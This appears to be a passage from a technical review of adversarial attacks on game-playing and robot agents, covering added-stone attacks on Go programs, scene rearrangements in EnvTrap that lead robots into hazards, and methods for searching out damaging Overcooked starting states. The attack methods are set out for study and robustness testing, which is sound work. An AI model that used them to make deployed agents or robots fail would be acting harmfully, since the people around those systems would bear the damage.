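The programs all shared the basic design of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. A network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance that the player to move will win. The program can play directly from the move probabilities, but it usually runs a tree search first, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The number of simulations measures how much the program searches.

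The attacker could add either one stone, or one black and one white, without changing whose turn it was. Each stone had to be "meaningless", which Lan and colleagues defined as having the same effect as passing. To judge this they used an examiner, which was KataGo, the strongest of the four programs they studied, running 800 simulations. If W(s) is the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning from board s, an altered board s′ qualified only if

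|W(s) − W(s′)| ≤ 0.1.

They also restricted the stones to territory that one player already controlled, where an extra stone usually achieves nothing and a person can quickly see that.

The added stones might also fool the examiner, particularly when the program under attack is also KataGo. To guard against this, Lan and colleagues made the examiner consider the best move from the original board when judging the altered one, so it could not overlook that move.

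They ran two versions of the attack. One targeted the program's estimate of who was winning. Writing w(s) for the tested program's estimate, this attack succeeded if

|w(s) − W(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |w(s′) − W(s′)| ≥ 0.5,

so the program had to be about right on the original board and badly wrong on the altered one. The other version targeted the program's choice of move. The program had to choose a good move on the original board and, on the altered board, one that cut the chance of winning by at least 0.5. Lan and colleagues also required the original move to remain good on the altered board, and the new move to be bad on the original one. A person could then compare the two moves directly. Some experiments raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

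#### Searching backwards

Even after Lan and colleagues excluded unsuitable positions and allowed only meaningless stones, an average game had about 600,000 altered boards. Running the examiner on every board would have been far too slow, so they found two ways to avoid doing so.

Lan and colleagues began at the end of each game and worked backwards. A stone that gains something late in the game would usually have gained something earlier too, when more of the board was open. So once the examiner found that a stone mattered in one position, they could mostly rule out that stone in all earlier positions. They prove this under assumptions that hold in most Go positions but not all.

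The larger saving came from a short piece of algebra. If the tested program is wrong by at least 0.5 on the altered board, and the examiner's estimate has moved by at most 0.1, then

|w(s′) − W(s)| ≥ |w(s′) − W(s′)| − |W(s′) − W(s)| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The left-hand side needs only the tested program's estimate for the altered board and the examiner's estimate for the original, which is already known. For example, if the examiner gives the original board a 0.9 chance of winning and the tested program gives an altered board 0.7, the difference is only 0.2, and the search can discard the altered board without running the examiner on it. This check eliminated more than 99% of candidates. Together, the two shortcuts usually made the search over a hundred times faster than brute force.

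The search needs the tested program's outputs but not its gradients. It also doesn't rely on guesses about which boards are promising, because the inequality discards only boards that are certain to fail. There is no equally simple shortcut for Wang and Liu's kitchens, because no examiner can give the best achievable return from a kitchen.

#### Results and the human check

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI on 99 games, which included games between programs, between a program and human champions, and between professionals. When the programs played from their networks alone, the attack with up to two stones and a threshold of 0.5 distorted the estimate of who was winning in 98% to 100% of games and produced a losing move in 92% to 97%.

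These figures are the percentages of games in which the attack found at least one bad board among the hundreds of thousands available. This is the right measure for an attacker, who needs only one bad board, but a user cannot infer from it how often a stray stone would cause trouble.

Tree search made KataGo less vulnerable to attack. Lan and colleagues tested this on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. With 25 simulations per move, the attack still produced a losing move in every game. With 50 simulations, it produced a losing move in 68% of games and a wrong estimate of who was winning in 58%. (The paper's abstract gives the 58% for losing moves, but the detailed results give it for wrong estimates.) A single added stone produced a losing move in only 21%. Each game accounts for about five percentage points because the sample is so small.

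Three amateur players then checked 100 randomly selected examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and agreed about the rest after longer thought and discussion. They recognised all the bad moves the program made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search, because the remaining mistakes were subtler.

The networks failed at least partly because they relied heavily on the most recent move, and a meaningless stone is recorded as that move. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the same recent moves. Without search, this lowered the success rate of the attack on moves from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

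The method also worked in NoGo, a related game on a 9 by 9 board. In this test, 10 of 20 games contained a board on which a normally dominant network made a mistake that a much weaker program could identify.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) objects that the altered boards are unrealistic. The record of moves implies that KataGo has just played a pointless stone, which it would not normally do. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would also have simpler ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection is sound for practical attacks. Legal play could reach these boards, but KataGo's own play would not, and the dependence on recent moves suggests that the strange record caused some of the errors. It is a weaker objection to using the boards as a test, since a person shown one of them would still find the right move.

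Lan and colleagues also did not measure return. They recorded a wrong estimate or a single bad move, but did not play the altered boards to the end to count the program's losses.

### Later attacks on Go programs

Lan and colleagues left open how an attacker could steer a program into one of its blind spots. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that steers KataGo into a different weakness, using only legal moves from an empty board. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. Although amateurs could easily beat this opponent, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% of the time when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than Lan and colleagues had tested.

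KataGo's developers responded by changing the starting states in training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that from December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's games against itself began from hand-written mid-game boards containing these rings. The developers later added more boards, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

The retrained program defended well against the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further. The new version won 65% of games against the KataGo network of December 2023, and another won 56% against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily. A third found an entirely different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Training on a set of bad starts protected the program against those starts and similar ones, but a new search found other bad starts.

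Changing the network has given mixed results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the usual layers, which look at small neighbourhoods, with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board. The attack's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games by the original opponent, and an opponent trained against the new network might have done better. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program with a transformer network, and ring attacks beat it too. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, so the win rates above are all for older networks.

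### Rearranging a robot's surroundings

*EnvTrap* (November 2026) studies the attack in a setting closer to a physical kitchen. The attacker may move objects before a robot starts work, but cannot add or remove any, change the robot's instructions, tamper with its sensors or inspect its neural network. Most of the robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

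For example, a robot told to "clear the desk" can normally pick up a book without trouble. If the attacker has arranged the scene so that the book supports a heavy object, picking up the book makes that object fall. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot causes no hazard in the original scene but causes one in the altered scene.

The scenes come in sets of three. The safe scene has an ordinary layout. The trap scene puts the same objects in a dangerous arrangement. The null-trap scene looks about as unusual as the trap but is not dangerous; for instance, the heavy object stands beside its support instead of on top of it. If robots cause harm in the trap but not in the null-trap, the scene's unusual appearance cannot fully explain the harm.

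To make these scenes, Liu and colleagues wrote a list of actions and the spatial relations that could make each one dangerous, then sampled layouts in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. No object could move more than half a metre, and the robot had to be able to see its target. Each set of three then had to pass three gates:

1. The trap must stay stable for 30 simulated seconds when the robot does nothing.
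2. The target action must cause the hazard in the trap scene, while the same sequence of actions must complete the task safely in the other two.
3. Five volunteers must all find the layouts plausible.

The result was 143 scene templates in seven families, including collapsing supports, doors that swing into objects, and obstacles between the robot and its target.

Across five control policies, robots caused a hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes, averaging 83.4%. In null-trap scenes the rate was at most 1.4%. The same policies completed 81.4% to 95.7% of safe scenes without a hazard. Between 83% and 90% of their actions were identical in the safe and trap scenes. Two systems that can predict future states before acting did no better, causing hazards in 81.4% and 86.4% of trap scenes.

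The pattern held on physical robots. Over 420 trials per condition, the hazard rate was 82.4% in trap scenes and 1.2% in null-trap scenes, although these robots completed only 59.0% of the safe scenes. Ten volunteers who looked at 30 of the simulated scenes were right about 96% of the time when judging whether the action was dangerous, so the images contained enough information to make that judgment.

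The high hazard rates partly reflect how Liu and colleagues chose the scenes. The second gate keeps only layouts in which the usual action is dangerous, so a robot that repeats it will nearly always fail. The 83.4% is best read as a measure of how rarely these robots adapt when they need to, rather than an estimate of how often a random rearrangement would be dangerous.

It is also unclear how many of the traps had a safe solution. The rules of the attack require the task to remain feasible, but none of the three gates checks that it can be done safely. Liu and colleagues report such a check only for two extra tasks, one with an object lodged in a drawer gap and one with an object in the path of a door. Robots caused hazards in 101 of 120 trials of those tasks, so the main result does not depend on impossible tasks. Some of the original tasks are harder to defend, such as putting plastic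 in a heated pan, where the only safe response may be to refuse.

The same question applies to the defence that Liu and colleagues propose. A separate model predicts the consequences of each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. On the physical robots, this cut the hazard rate from 82.4% to 19.5%, and success in safe scenes barely changed. But a robot that stops in front of a trap also avoids the hazard, and they did not measure how often the protected robots finished the task safely in trap scenes.

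*EnvTrap* shows that rearranging objects can be enough to cause harm, but little of it applies directly to the search for bad starting states in Overcooked. The robots move in continuous space, where the attacker can shift an object by any distance up to the limit, so there are infinitely many possible edits. The attack builds one kind of trap at a time instead of searching for the worst layout. It is also evaluated by hazard rather than return, so a robot that clears the desk but breaks a vase has caused a hazard even though it might still earn full reward for the task.

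The null-trap scenes are easier to reuse. Wang and Liu compare their chosen starts with random ones, which usually differ in both the objects and their positions. A closer control would keep the same three objects but move them to other counters. If the agent failed only with the original arrangement, the presence of extra objects alone could not explain the failure.

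## Scoring a perturbation without playing the episode

An attacker can rank all 4,007 altered versions of the hypothetical kitchen by a surrogate score, a quick-to-compute estimate of how much damage a set of edits will do, and then play full games only from the highest-scoring starts.

### From recorded games to a gradient score

Wang and Liu first record games from the standard kitchen. At each step t they note the chefs' state sᵃₜ, the state of the surroundings sᵉₜ, and the agent's preferred action a*ₜ, which is the one its policy makes most probable. They then look for edits that make the agent less likely to take these actions:

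minimise E[ π(a*ₜ | sᵃₜ, ŝᵉₜ) ] over ŝᵉ₀ in Ŝᵉ, subject to D(sᵉ₀, ŝᵉ₀) ≤ ε.

The average is over the recorded steps. The chefs stay where they were in the recording, and ŝᵉₜ is an estimate of how the rest of the kitchen would look at step t if the game had started from the altered starting state.

The objective counts any departure from the agent's preferred action, whatever the agent does instead. Wang and Liu chose it because they observed that altered kitchens mostly make agents incompetent and less often lead them to pursue the wrong goal competently.

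Computing the average exactly takes one network call per recorded step for each candidate kitchen. With a single 800-step recording, 4,007 kitchens need about 3.2 million calls. To avoid this, Wang and Liu use a first-order expansion, which approximates a curve by the straight line that touches it at a known point. Let gₜ be the gradient of π(a*ₜ | sᵃₜ, sᵉₜ) with respect to the numbers that describe the surroundings. Then

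π(a*ₜ | sᵃₜ, ŝᵉₜ) ≈ π(a*ₜ | sᵃₜ, sᵉₜ) + gₜ · (ŝᵉₜ − sᵉₜ).

They also assume that the edits change the surroundings by the same amount at every step, so that ŝᵉₜ − sᵉₜ = ŝᵉ₀ − sᵉ₀. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking. Dropping it, flipping the sign so that a higher score means a larger fall in probability, and adding up the steps gives Wang and Liu's score:

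J(ŝᵉ₀) = Σₜ gₜ · (sᵉ₀ − ŝᵉ₀).

The order of subtraction determines the sign of the score. Suppose an onion raises one input from 0 to 1, and the gradient for that input is −0.2 at some step. The linear approximation predicts that the onion lowers the probability of the usual action by 0.2, and the formula correctly gives this drop a positive score, −0.2 × (0 − 1) = +0.2. However, the sentence below the formula in the paper reverses the subtraction, as ŝᵉ₀ − sᵉ₀. An attacker who used that version would select the edits that make the agent most confident in its usual actions.

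### Why the best edits add up

In Wang and Liu's version of Overcooked, each unit edit changes its own part of the agent's input. If edit i changes the input by δᵢ, a set of edits changes it by the sum of their δᵢ, and the score splits in the same way:

J = Σᵢ jᵢ, where jᵢ = −Σₜ gₜ · δᵢ.

The attacker therefore needs only one score per unit edit. In the hypothetical kitchen, 30 scores are enough to rank all 4,007 altered versions. Edits conflict only when they use the same counter or pot, so the attacker can keep the best edit for each counter or pot and then take the three with the highest scores, leaving out any that are negative.

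Here is an example with made-up scores and a budget of three:

| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| Onion on counter 1 | 9 |
| Dish on counter 1 | 8 |
| Dish on counter 4 | 6 |
| Two onions in the pot | 3 |
| Onion on counter 6 | −2 |

The top two edits both need counter 1, so the attacker puts the onion there instead of the dish. The best set is the onion on counter 1, the dish on counter 4 and the two onions in the pot, for a total of 18. With a budget of four, the attacker would still make only these three edits, because adding the onion on counter 6 would lower the total.

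Over an 800-step recording, a score of 18 means that the probability of the usual action should fall by an average of 0.0225 per step, not that the agent will lose 18 points.

The scores add up only because the approximation is linear. In the network, a combination of objects can change the output in a way that none of them does alone. For example, if the chefs can pass onions across either of two counters, blocking one makes little difference, but blocking both stops them from passing onions. Each edit would get a low score, so the attacker would overlook the pair.

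### When the score is misleading

The formula requires the altered kitchen to differ from the recorded one in the same way at all 800 steps. Wang and Liu state a weaker assumption, that the difference does not shrink in successful attacks. The difference could still grow or be replaced by another, and either would make the formula inaccurate.

The assumption can fail. Suppose a stray dish on the counter lowers the probability of the usual action by 0.01 at every step until a chef uses it to serve the first soup at step 30. Its real contribution is 0.3, but the formula gives it a score of 8. Restricting the assumption to successful attacks doesn't solve this, because the attacker uses the score to find out which attacks will succeed. The calculation can also include impossible states. If a chef in the recording puts an onion on that counter at step 200, adding the dish would put two objects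 on one counter.

Even if the dish stays where it is, the chefs may leave their recorded path. Suppose one edit lowers the probability of the usual action by 0.9 at a single step, after which a chef gets stuck in a corner for the rest of the game. This edit scores 0.9. Another edit that lowers the probability by 0.01 at every step scores 8, although it causes only a few stray moves and hardly affects the number of soups. Wang and Liu acknowledge that they ignore such chain reactions to save computation.

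The straight-line estimate can also be inaccurate when an input jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent is choosing between two actions, and the probability of its usual one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z measures how strongly the network favours it. Suppose also that z changes at a constant rate as the input rises from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Change in z | Fall predicted by the gradient | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
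| A | from 6 to −6 | 0.03 | 0.995 |
| B | from 0.4 to 0 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

Edit A reverses the agent's choice but has a lower gradient score than edit B. The probability curve is almost flat where the agent gives its action a probability near 1, so the gradient there is close to zero. A well-trained agent may be this confident at many of the important steps.

The attacker can easily avoid this problem by running the network on the altered input instead of estimating the result. For 30 unit edits and one 800-step recording, this takes 24,800 network calls, including one per step for the unaltered kitchen. That is less than a third of the game steps that Wang and Liu play from a single start.

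This scoring also works for an attacker who cannot read the network but can obtain its action probabilities. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019) estimate gradients by changing each input slightly up and down and comparing the outputs. This takes 2n queries for n inputs, and the error can grow with the square of the size of the change. A kitchen of 5 by 5 cells with 26 numbers per cell would need 1,300 queries per recorded step. Testing the 30 possible edits directly needs only 31, one for each edit and one for the original state, and gives the exact effect of each whole-object edit on the action probabilities.

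More accurate action probabilities don't make the score a better measure of harm when a less likely action is no worse than the usual one. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that lowering the probability of an agent's preferred action may lead only to safe states "where any action is acceptable". For example, while a soup cooks, it may not matter whether a chef waits or paces about. An edit that makes the chef pace instead of wait would then get a high score without reducing the amount of soup made.

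An agent can also change its actions because it is adapting correctly. If the pot already contains two onions, the chefs should fetch one more instead of three, but the score counts this change as damage. The score can also miss harm that comes from failing to change behaviour, as happened with Liu and colleagues' robots.

Xiao and colleagues suggest focusing on the steps where the estimated values of the available actions differ most. Their proof that focusing on these steps lowers the return more assumes that a wider spread of values means a larger loss, which is true only if the agent switches to a sufficiently bad action. It is still a sensible rule of thumb because it would give little weight to steps where a chef paces while the soup cooks.

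Despite these problems, the gradient score is informative. The kitchens Wang and Liu chose with it hurt standard agents' performance more than random ones did, even when the random edits had passed the same familiarity filter. But this comparison tests the finished kitchens rather than the individual assumptions, so it does not show how much damage kitchens chosen with a more accurate score could do.

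### Scoring with the agent's critic

An agent trained with PPO already has a critic that estimates returns. The attacker can give it each altered kitchen and look for the lowest value, or equivalently the highest

V̂(s₀) − V̂(ŝ₀),

where V̂ is the critic's estimate. This takes one network call per kitchen, so the attacker can score all 4,007 with 4,007 calls. There is no need for recorded games or a straight-line approximation, and the estimate can reflect interactions between objects. It also aims at the right quantity, since a chef who paces harmlessly while the soup cooks does not lower the return.

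To make training harder, Schott and colleagues used the critic's gradient to shift the input towards a lower estimated value, then changed the simulated environment so that its true state matched the new input. They report that this made agents more robust than training against a learned adversary did. The result shows that critic-guided changes are useful for training, but not that a critic can reliably pick the worst starting state.

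The main weakness is that the critic learned from the same narrow set of states as the policy. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) examines value estimates for new combinations of familiar objects, and most altered kitchens are such combinations. In a simulated roundabout, the estimates for unfamiliar combinations were similar to those for familiar ones, whether the agent then succeeded or failed. A kitchen critic with the same fault might predict a normal score for a start from which the agent never delivers a soup.

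Duan and colleagues tested an agent that learned from a fixed set of recorded data, so their result does not directly measure how reliable a PPO critic is. But a PPO critic also learns only from the kitchens that appear in training. If it wrongly predicts a low return for a kitchen, the attacker will discover the mistake in a few test games, but the attacker will never test a kitchen for which it wrongly predicts a normal return.

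Discounting causes a smaller problem, because critics usually estimate discounted returns while the attacker cares about the total score. With a discount factor of 0.99, a soup delivered at step 400 counts for less than 2% of its points, so the critic's estimate would barely drop for an agent that cooks normally at first and gets stuck halfway through the game.

The attacker can train a separate critic instead of using the agent's own. Zhang and colleagues do this, and warn that how well a critic-based attack on observations works depends strongly on how good the critic is. They note that, for attacks on actions, an attacker can learn such a critic by observing the agent and the environment, without access to the network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses 30 different training settings for this kind of critic, so a good one may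 take some work to train. For a starting-state attack, the obvious improvement would be to train the critic on games that begin in cluttered kitchens.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues dealt with a harder version of this problem in 2018, in which failures were too rare to learn from directly. Their simulated humanoid started in a given pose and had to stay standing. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Recording enough falls to train a predictor would have taken longer than training the agent.

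Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on the training log to estimate f(x, θ), the probability of failure from starting condition x for the version of the agent described by θ. In the simplest case, θ is how far training had progressed, but it can also include the amount of random exploration, since an agent that sometimes acts at random will fail more often. The predictor needs only starting conditions and outcomes, not gradients from the agent.

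They explain why this can work with an idealised case in which the failure probability is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ).

Here g describes how difficult the start is, and h describes how prone that version of the agent is to failure. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its episodes provide examples of difficult starts 100 times as quickly. Even if the predictor gets h badly wrong for the final agent, the error multiplies every start's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

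To search for a failure, they drew a batch of random starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. Each batch contained 1,000 starts for a driving agent and 10,000 for the humanoid. The table gives medians over five agents in each domain.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
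| Episodes to a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time with random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor, including training it | About 6 minutes | About 76 minutes |

The time savings are smaller, at 27 and 61 times, because they account for the time spent training the predictor. An attacker who tests the same agent repeatedly has to train the predictor only once.

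The method depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the final one, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They also reran the final agents from the exact starts that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of about 10,000 episodes, and one agent did not fail from any of the old starts. The final agents had learned to handle many of the poses that had once caused falls, but the predictor could still find new, similar poses that made them fall.

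Neither domain is discrete. The driving starts are track shapes described by 12 numbers, and the humanoid starts are standing poses. Training in both covered a wide range of starts. An ordinary Overcooked agent always starts from the same kitchen, so its log contains only one value of x, and a predictor trained on that log could not learn how clutter affects the outcome. The attacker would first have to run the agent, or saved earlier versions of it, from randomly altered kitchens. Even random clutter lowers the scores of Wang and Liu's agents considerably, so failures would not be rare, and the attacker could probably train a predictor on the final agent without using the earlier versions.

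### Predictors for partly discrete starts

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) builds on this approach with a tool called Indago. Indago also trains a predictor on the training log, but then repeatedly modifies promising starts to raise their predicted failure probability. It found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' method, which takes a random batch of starts and picks the one it predicts is most likely to fail.

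In one of Indago's tasks, an agent must park a car in a chosen space. This task is closer to the kitchen because 20 of the 24 numbers describing the start are zeros and ones that record which spaces are occupied. Indago can compute gradients through its own predictor to decide which feature to change, so the attacker does not need access to the agent's network. However, the gradients are only as good as the predictor, and they must still approximate the effect of a full jump from 0 to 1.

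Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a second objective that rewards starts that differ from those already selected. They report up to 40% more distinct failures than Indago in parking and up to 83% more in a driving task. This variety would help a tester who wants to find several weaknesses, but is of little use to an attacker who needs only one bad start.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, checked how far old failures still apply. They reran logged starts from three tasks with the final agents, and found that 2% of the outcomes changed in parking, 8% for a humanoid and 10% in a driving task called DonkeyCar. These percentages look reassuring, but most logged episodes were successes. The counts imply a much higher turnover among the failures:

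| Task | Logged failures that failed again | Logged successes that failed when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | About 40% | About 0.5% |
| Humanoid | About 41% | About 4% |
| DonkeyCar | About 62% | About 6% |

An old failure is far from certain to recur, but a new failure is roughly 10 to 90 times as likely when there was an old one. This is good evidence for shared failures, at least in these tasks. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since each start was rerun only once.

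### Predicting the whole episode

Indago's predictor estimates the probability of failure directly from the starting state. Xu and colleagues instead trained a world model, a network that predicts step by step how a situation will develop. They used the observations, actions and rewards from the training log, none of which Indago's predictor uses.

Given a new start, the model predicts the agent's action, then the next state, then the next action, and so on. At each step it also estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and the probability yₜ that such an ending would be a failure. The score for one imagined episode is

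Σₜ (probability of reaching step t) × dₜ × yₜ,

and DreamTest averages this over several imagined episodes. Scoring a start takes about a millisecond per model, without running the simulator or the agent. At that rate, one model could score the 4,007 kitchens in about four seconds.

Xu and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked failures above successes, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets the overall failure rate, which was 0.026 for parking, 0.070 for the humanoid and 0.115 for DonkeyCar.

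| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full imagined episode | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Half the maximum length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| No imagined steps | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Separate classifier, using only the start | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The version with no imagined steps was at a disadvantage because the part of the model that predicts failure had trained only on the ends of episodes. The separate classifier, which used the same model's representation of the start, is a fairer comparison. It did almost as well as the full method for the humanoid, whose initial pose largely determines whether it falls, but much worse in DonkeyCar, where failure depends on a long interaction between the car and the road. An 800-step cooking game is probably more like DonkeyCar, so a score that follows the episode could detect some of the chain reactions that Wang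 and Liu's score does not account for.

The better rankings also helped find more failures. With 50 simulator tests per method, the best versions of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Bartlett and colleagues' method found 5.7 in parking, hardly more than the 5.4 from a single Indago predictor with a genetic algorithm, so the extra objective seems to have helped little by this measure.

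Unfamiliar starts remain difficult. When the target was a parking space never used as a goal in training, DreamTest scored 0.067 and the best alternative scored 0.058, not a significant difference. The imagined agent is a copy trained on recorded behaviour, so it might keep cooking in a cluttered kitchen where the real agent would freeze. Xu and colleagues plan to try using the real policy inside the imagined episodes. In Overcooked, an attacker who has the policy can run it in the game itself, which is already a fast simulator. A learned model would be more useful for robots and other systems where each test is slow.

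## Enumeration, local search and integer programming

A surrogate score can rank starting states, but the attacker still needs a way to choose which ones to consider. The simplest method is to pick permitted starting states at random, play games from each, and keep the one with the lowest average return. This requires no access to the agent's network.

### Random sampling and full enumeration

Suppose an attacker would settle for any of the worst 1% of the 4,007 altered kitchens. The chance that n random picks include at least one of them is about

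1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 33% for 40 picks and 95% for 300. At 100 games per kitchen, 300 picks take 30,000 games, or 24 million steps. They include the single worst kitchen only about 7% of the time.

Random sampling therefore works when bad starts are common. Uesato and colleagues warn that when they are rare, it can miss an agent's failures entirely, and developers may then release an unsafe agent. Their typical humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes, so 300 random episodes would contain no fall 99.7% of the time.

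Wang and Liu compare their attack with 40 random starts for each agent, but report the average score over all 40. That average measures how much harm typical clutter does. An attacker using random search would keep only the worst of the 40, so the reported average makes random search look weaker than it is.

Full enumeration tests every permitted start, so it always includes the worst one, although chance variation between games can still prevent it from being identified. Screening every start with a few games first reduces the computation. Three games from each of the 4,007 kitchens take 9.6 million steps, and 100 games from each of the worst 100 take another 8 million. The total is about a twentieth of what 100 games from every kitchen would take. But a kitchen that ruins 60% of games has a 6% chance of ruining none of its first three, so screening can discard a very damaging start.

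Enumeration comes to require a lot of computation even when the attacker can rule out most edits in advance. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on planners, programs that compute a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The attacker removes a few of the available actions, such as flying a particular plane between two airports. Panda and Vorobeychik point out that removing an action is equivalent to changing the starting state, because one can add a yes-or-no feature that the action requires and switch it off at the start.

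If the planner has found the cheapest plan, removing an action outside that plan changes nothing. An attacker who can remove one action therefore needs to try only the p actions in the plan. Including the run that finds the original plan, this takes p + 1 runs of the planner, or 21 for a plan with 20 actions. For two removals, Vie and colleagues count one run for every ordered pair of actions in the original plan, plus the first run:

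p(p − 1) + 1,

which is 381 for the same plan. For k removals the number grows in proportion to pᵏ.

Searching only pairs of actions from the original plan can miss the most damaging pair. Suppose two bridges cross a river and the original plan uses the northern one. The most damaging attack closes both bridges, but the search never considers closing the southern bridge because it is not in the original plan. To find this attack, the attacker has to replan after removing each action and pick the second action from the new plan. If the new plans have about 22 actions each, this takes about 461 runs.

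With trained agents, the attacker cannot take the same shortcut of discarding an edit just because it lies outside the agent's usual route. An onion on a counter that no chef ever uses can still change a network's output.

Vie and colleagues prove that finding the best set of actions to remove is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore use an approximation that stores successful attacks on small problems and applies them to larger ones. In 15-by-15 mazes, removing one action made the route longer or impossible in 66.9% of cases, and removing two did so in 82.7%. In some domains from a planning competition, removing three of more than 500 actions made 70% of the problems unsolvable. Much of this damage comes from making the task itself harder or impossible, which retraining an agent could not undo.

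### Edits that do little harm alone

Wang and Liu add up the gradient scores of single edits instead of searching through combinations of edits. They note that a genetic algorithm could handle the general problem, but consider it unnecessary in Overcooked.

The harm may not add up the way the scores do. Suppose the chefs can pass onions across counter A or counter B, while C and D are ordinary counters elsewhere. The attacker may cover two of the four. The table gives invented average returns for an agent that never clears a covered counter.

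| Counters covered | Agent's return |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| A only, or B only | 290 |
| C only | 270 |
| D only | 275 |
| A and C, or B and C | 260 |
| A and D, or B and D | 265 |
| C and D | 245 |
| A and B | 60 |

The agent loses 10 points if the attacker covers A, because the chefs can still use B, but it loses 240 if the attacker covers both, because the chefs can no longer pass onions. An attacker who tests each counter separately and combines the two most damaging edits will choose C and D, which leaves a return of 245.

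A greedy search makes the best single edit, tests the remaining edits in the altered kitchen, and again makes the best one. This detects interactions with objects already in place. But here the search covers C first, because that gives the lowest return after one edit, 270. It then covers D, which lowers the return to 245, whereas covering A or B would lower it only to 260. A third edit would not help much, because the search could then cover only one of the two hand-over counters.

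A standard theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least half the largest possible fall in return if extra edits never help the agent and no edit does more harm after other edits than it would have done before them. The hand-over counters break the second condition. Covering B lowers the return by 10 points when A is free and by 230 points when A is covered. Greedy search achieves a fall of 55 points here, less than a quarter of the possible 240.

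Testing all six pairs finds A and B. In the larger hypothetical kitchen, the attacker would test 30 single edits and 417 pairs, then try up to 26 additions to the worst pair. This takes at most 473 tests, compared with at most 84 for greedy search and 4,007 for full enumeration. Testing pairs first could still miss three edits that do harm only together, as they might in a kitchen with three hand-over counters.

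### Local search and restarts

Local search starts from a complete set of edits and makes small changes to it. In the example, the attacker could replace one covered counter with another whenever this lowers the return. If the search starts from C and D, every swap raises the return to 260 or 265, so it stops there. If it starts from A and C, replacing C with B lowers the return from 260 to 60. The search succeeds from any pair that includes A or B if it always takes the best swap.

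Restarting from random sets of edits therefore helps. If the larger kitchen has two hand-over counters, a random set of three edits covers at least one of them 38% of the time, and at least one of five random sets does so 91% of the time. From such a set, swapping one edit can cover the other counter. Testing every way to swap one of the three edits takes at most 75 tests, though the search may need several rounds before no swap improves the result.

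An attacker stuck at C and D can therefore either change two objects at once or restart elsewhere. A similar choice arises in automated planning when a greedy search reaches a region where its estimates give no useful direction. The search can either examine all nearby states in order of distance, or take random walks and restart when these fail. According to *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (2025), each approach works better on some problems, and researchers do not yet fully understand when to prefer which.

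### Mazes that defeat trained agents

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) searched for environments in which trained agents, rather than planners, perform badly. The agents had to find a goal in procedurally generated three-dimensional mazes, seen from a first-person view. Agents had recently reached human-level average performance on this task, but by optimising the maze structure, the researchers found layouts in which the agents failed to reach the goal.

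Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, so task difficulty probably does not explain those failures. By contrast, the score-minimising adversary that Dennis and colleagues trained could wall off the goal. The failures also transferred to other agents, including some with very different network architectures, so an attacker could search for bad mazes using a substitute agent and need few or no games with the real target.

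The maze result also shows that varied training does not rule out such failures. Wang and Liu's standard agents had trained from a single bare kitchen, so their failures in cluttered kitchens are not very surprising. Agents that navigate generated mazes face many layouts, yet a search still found mazes in which they failed. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues likewise argue that average performance is not informative enough when there are many possible environments, and they propose choosing environments strategically.

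### Integer programming

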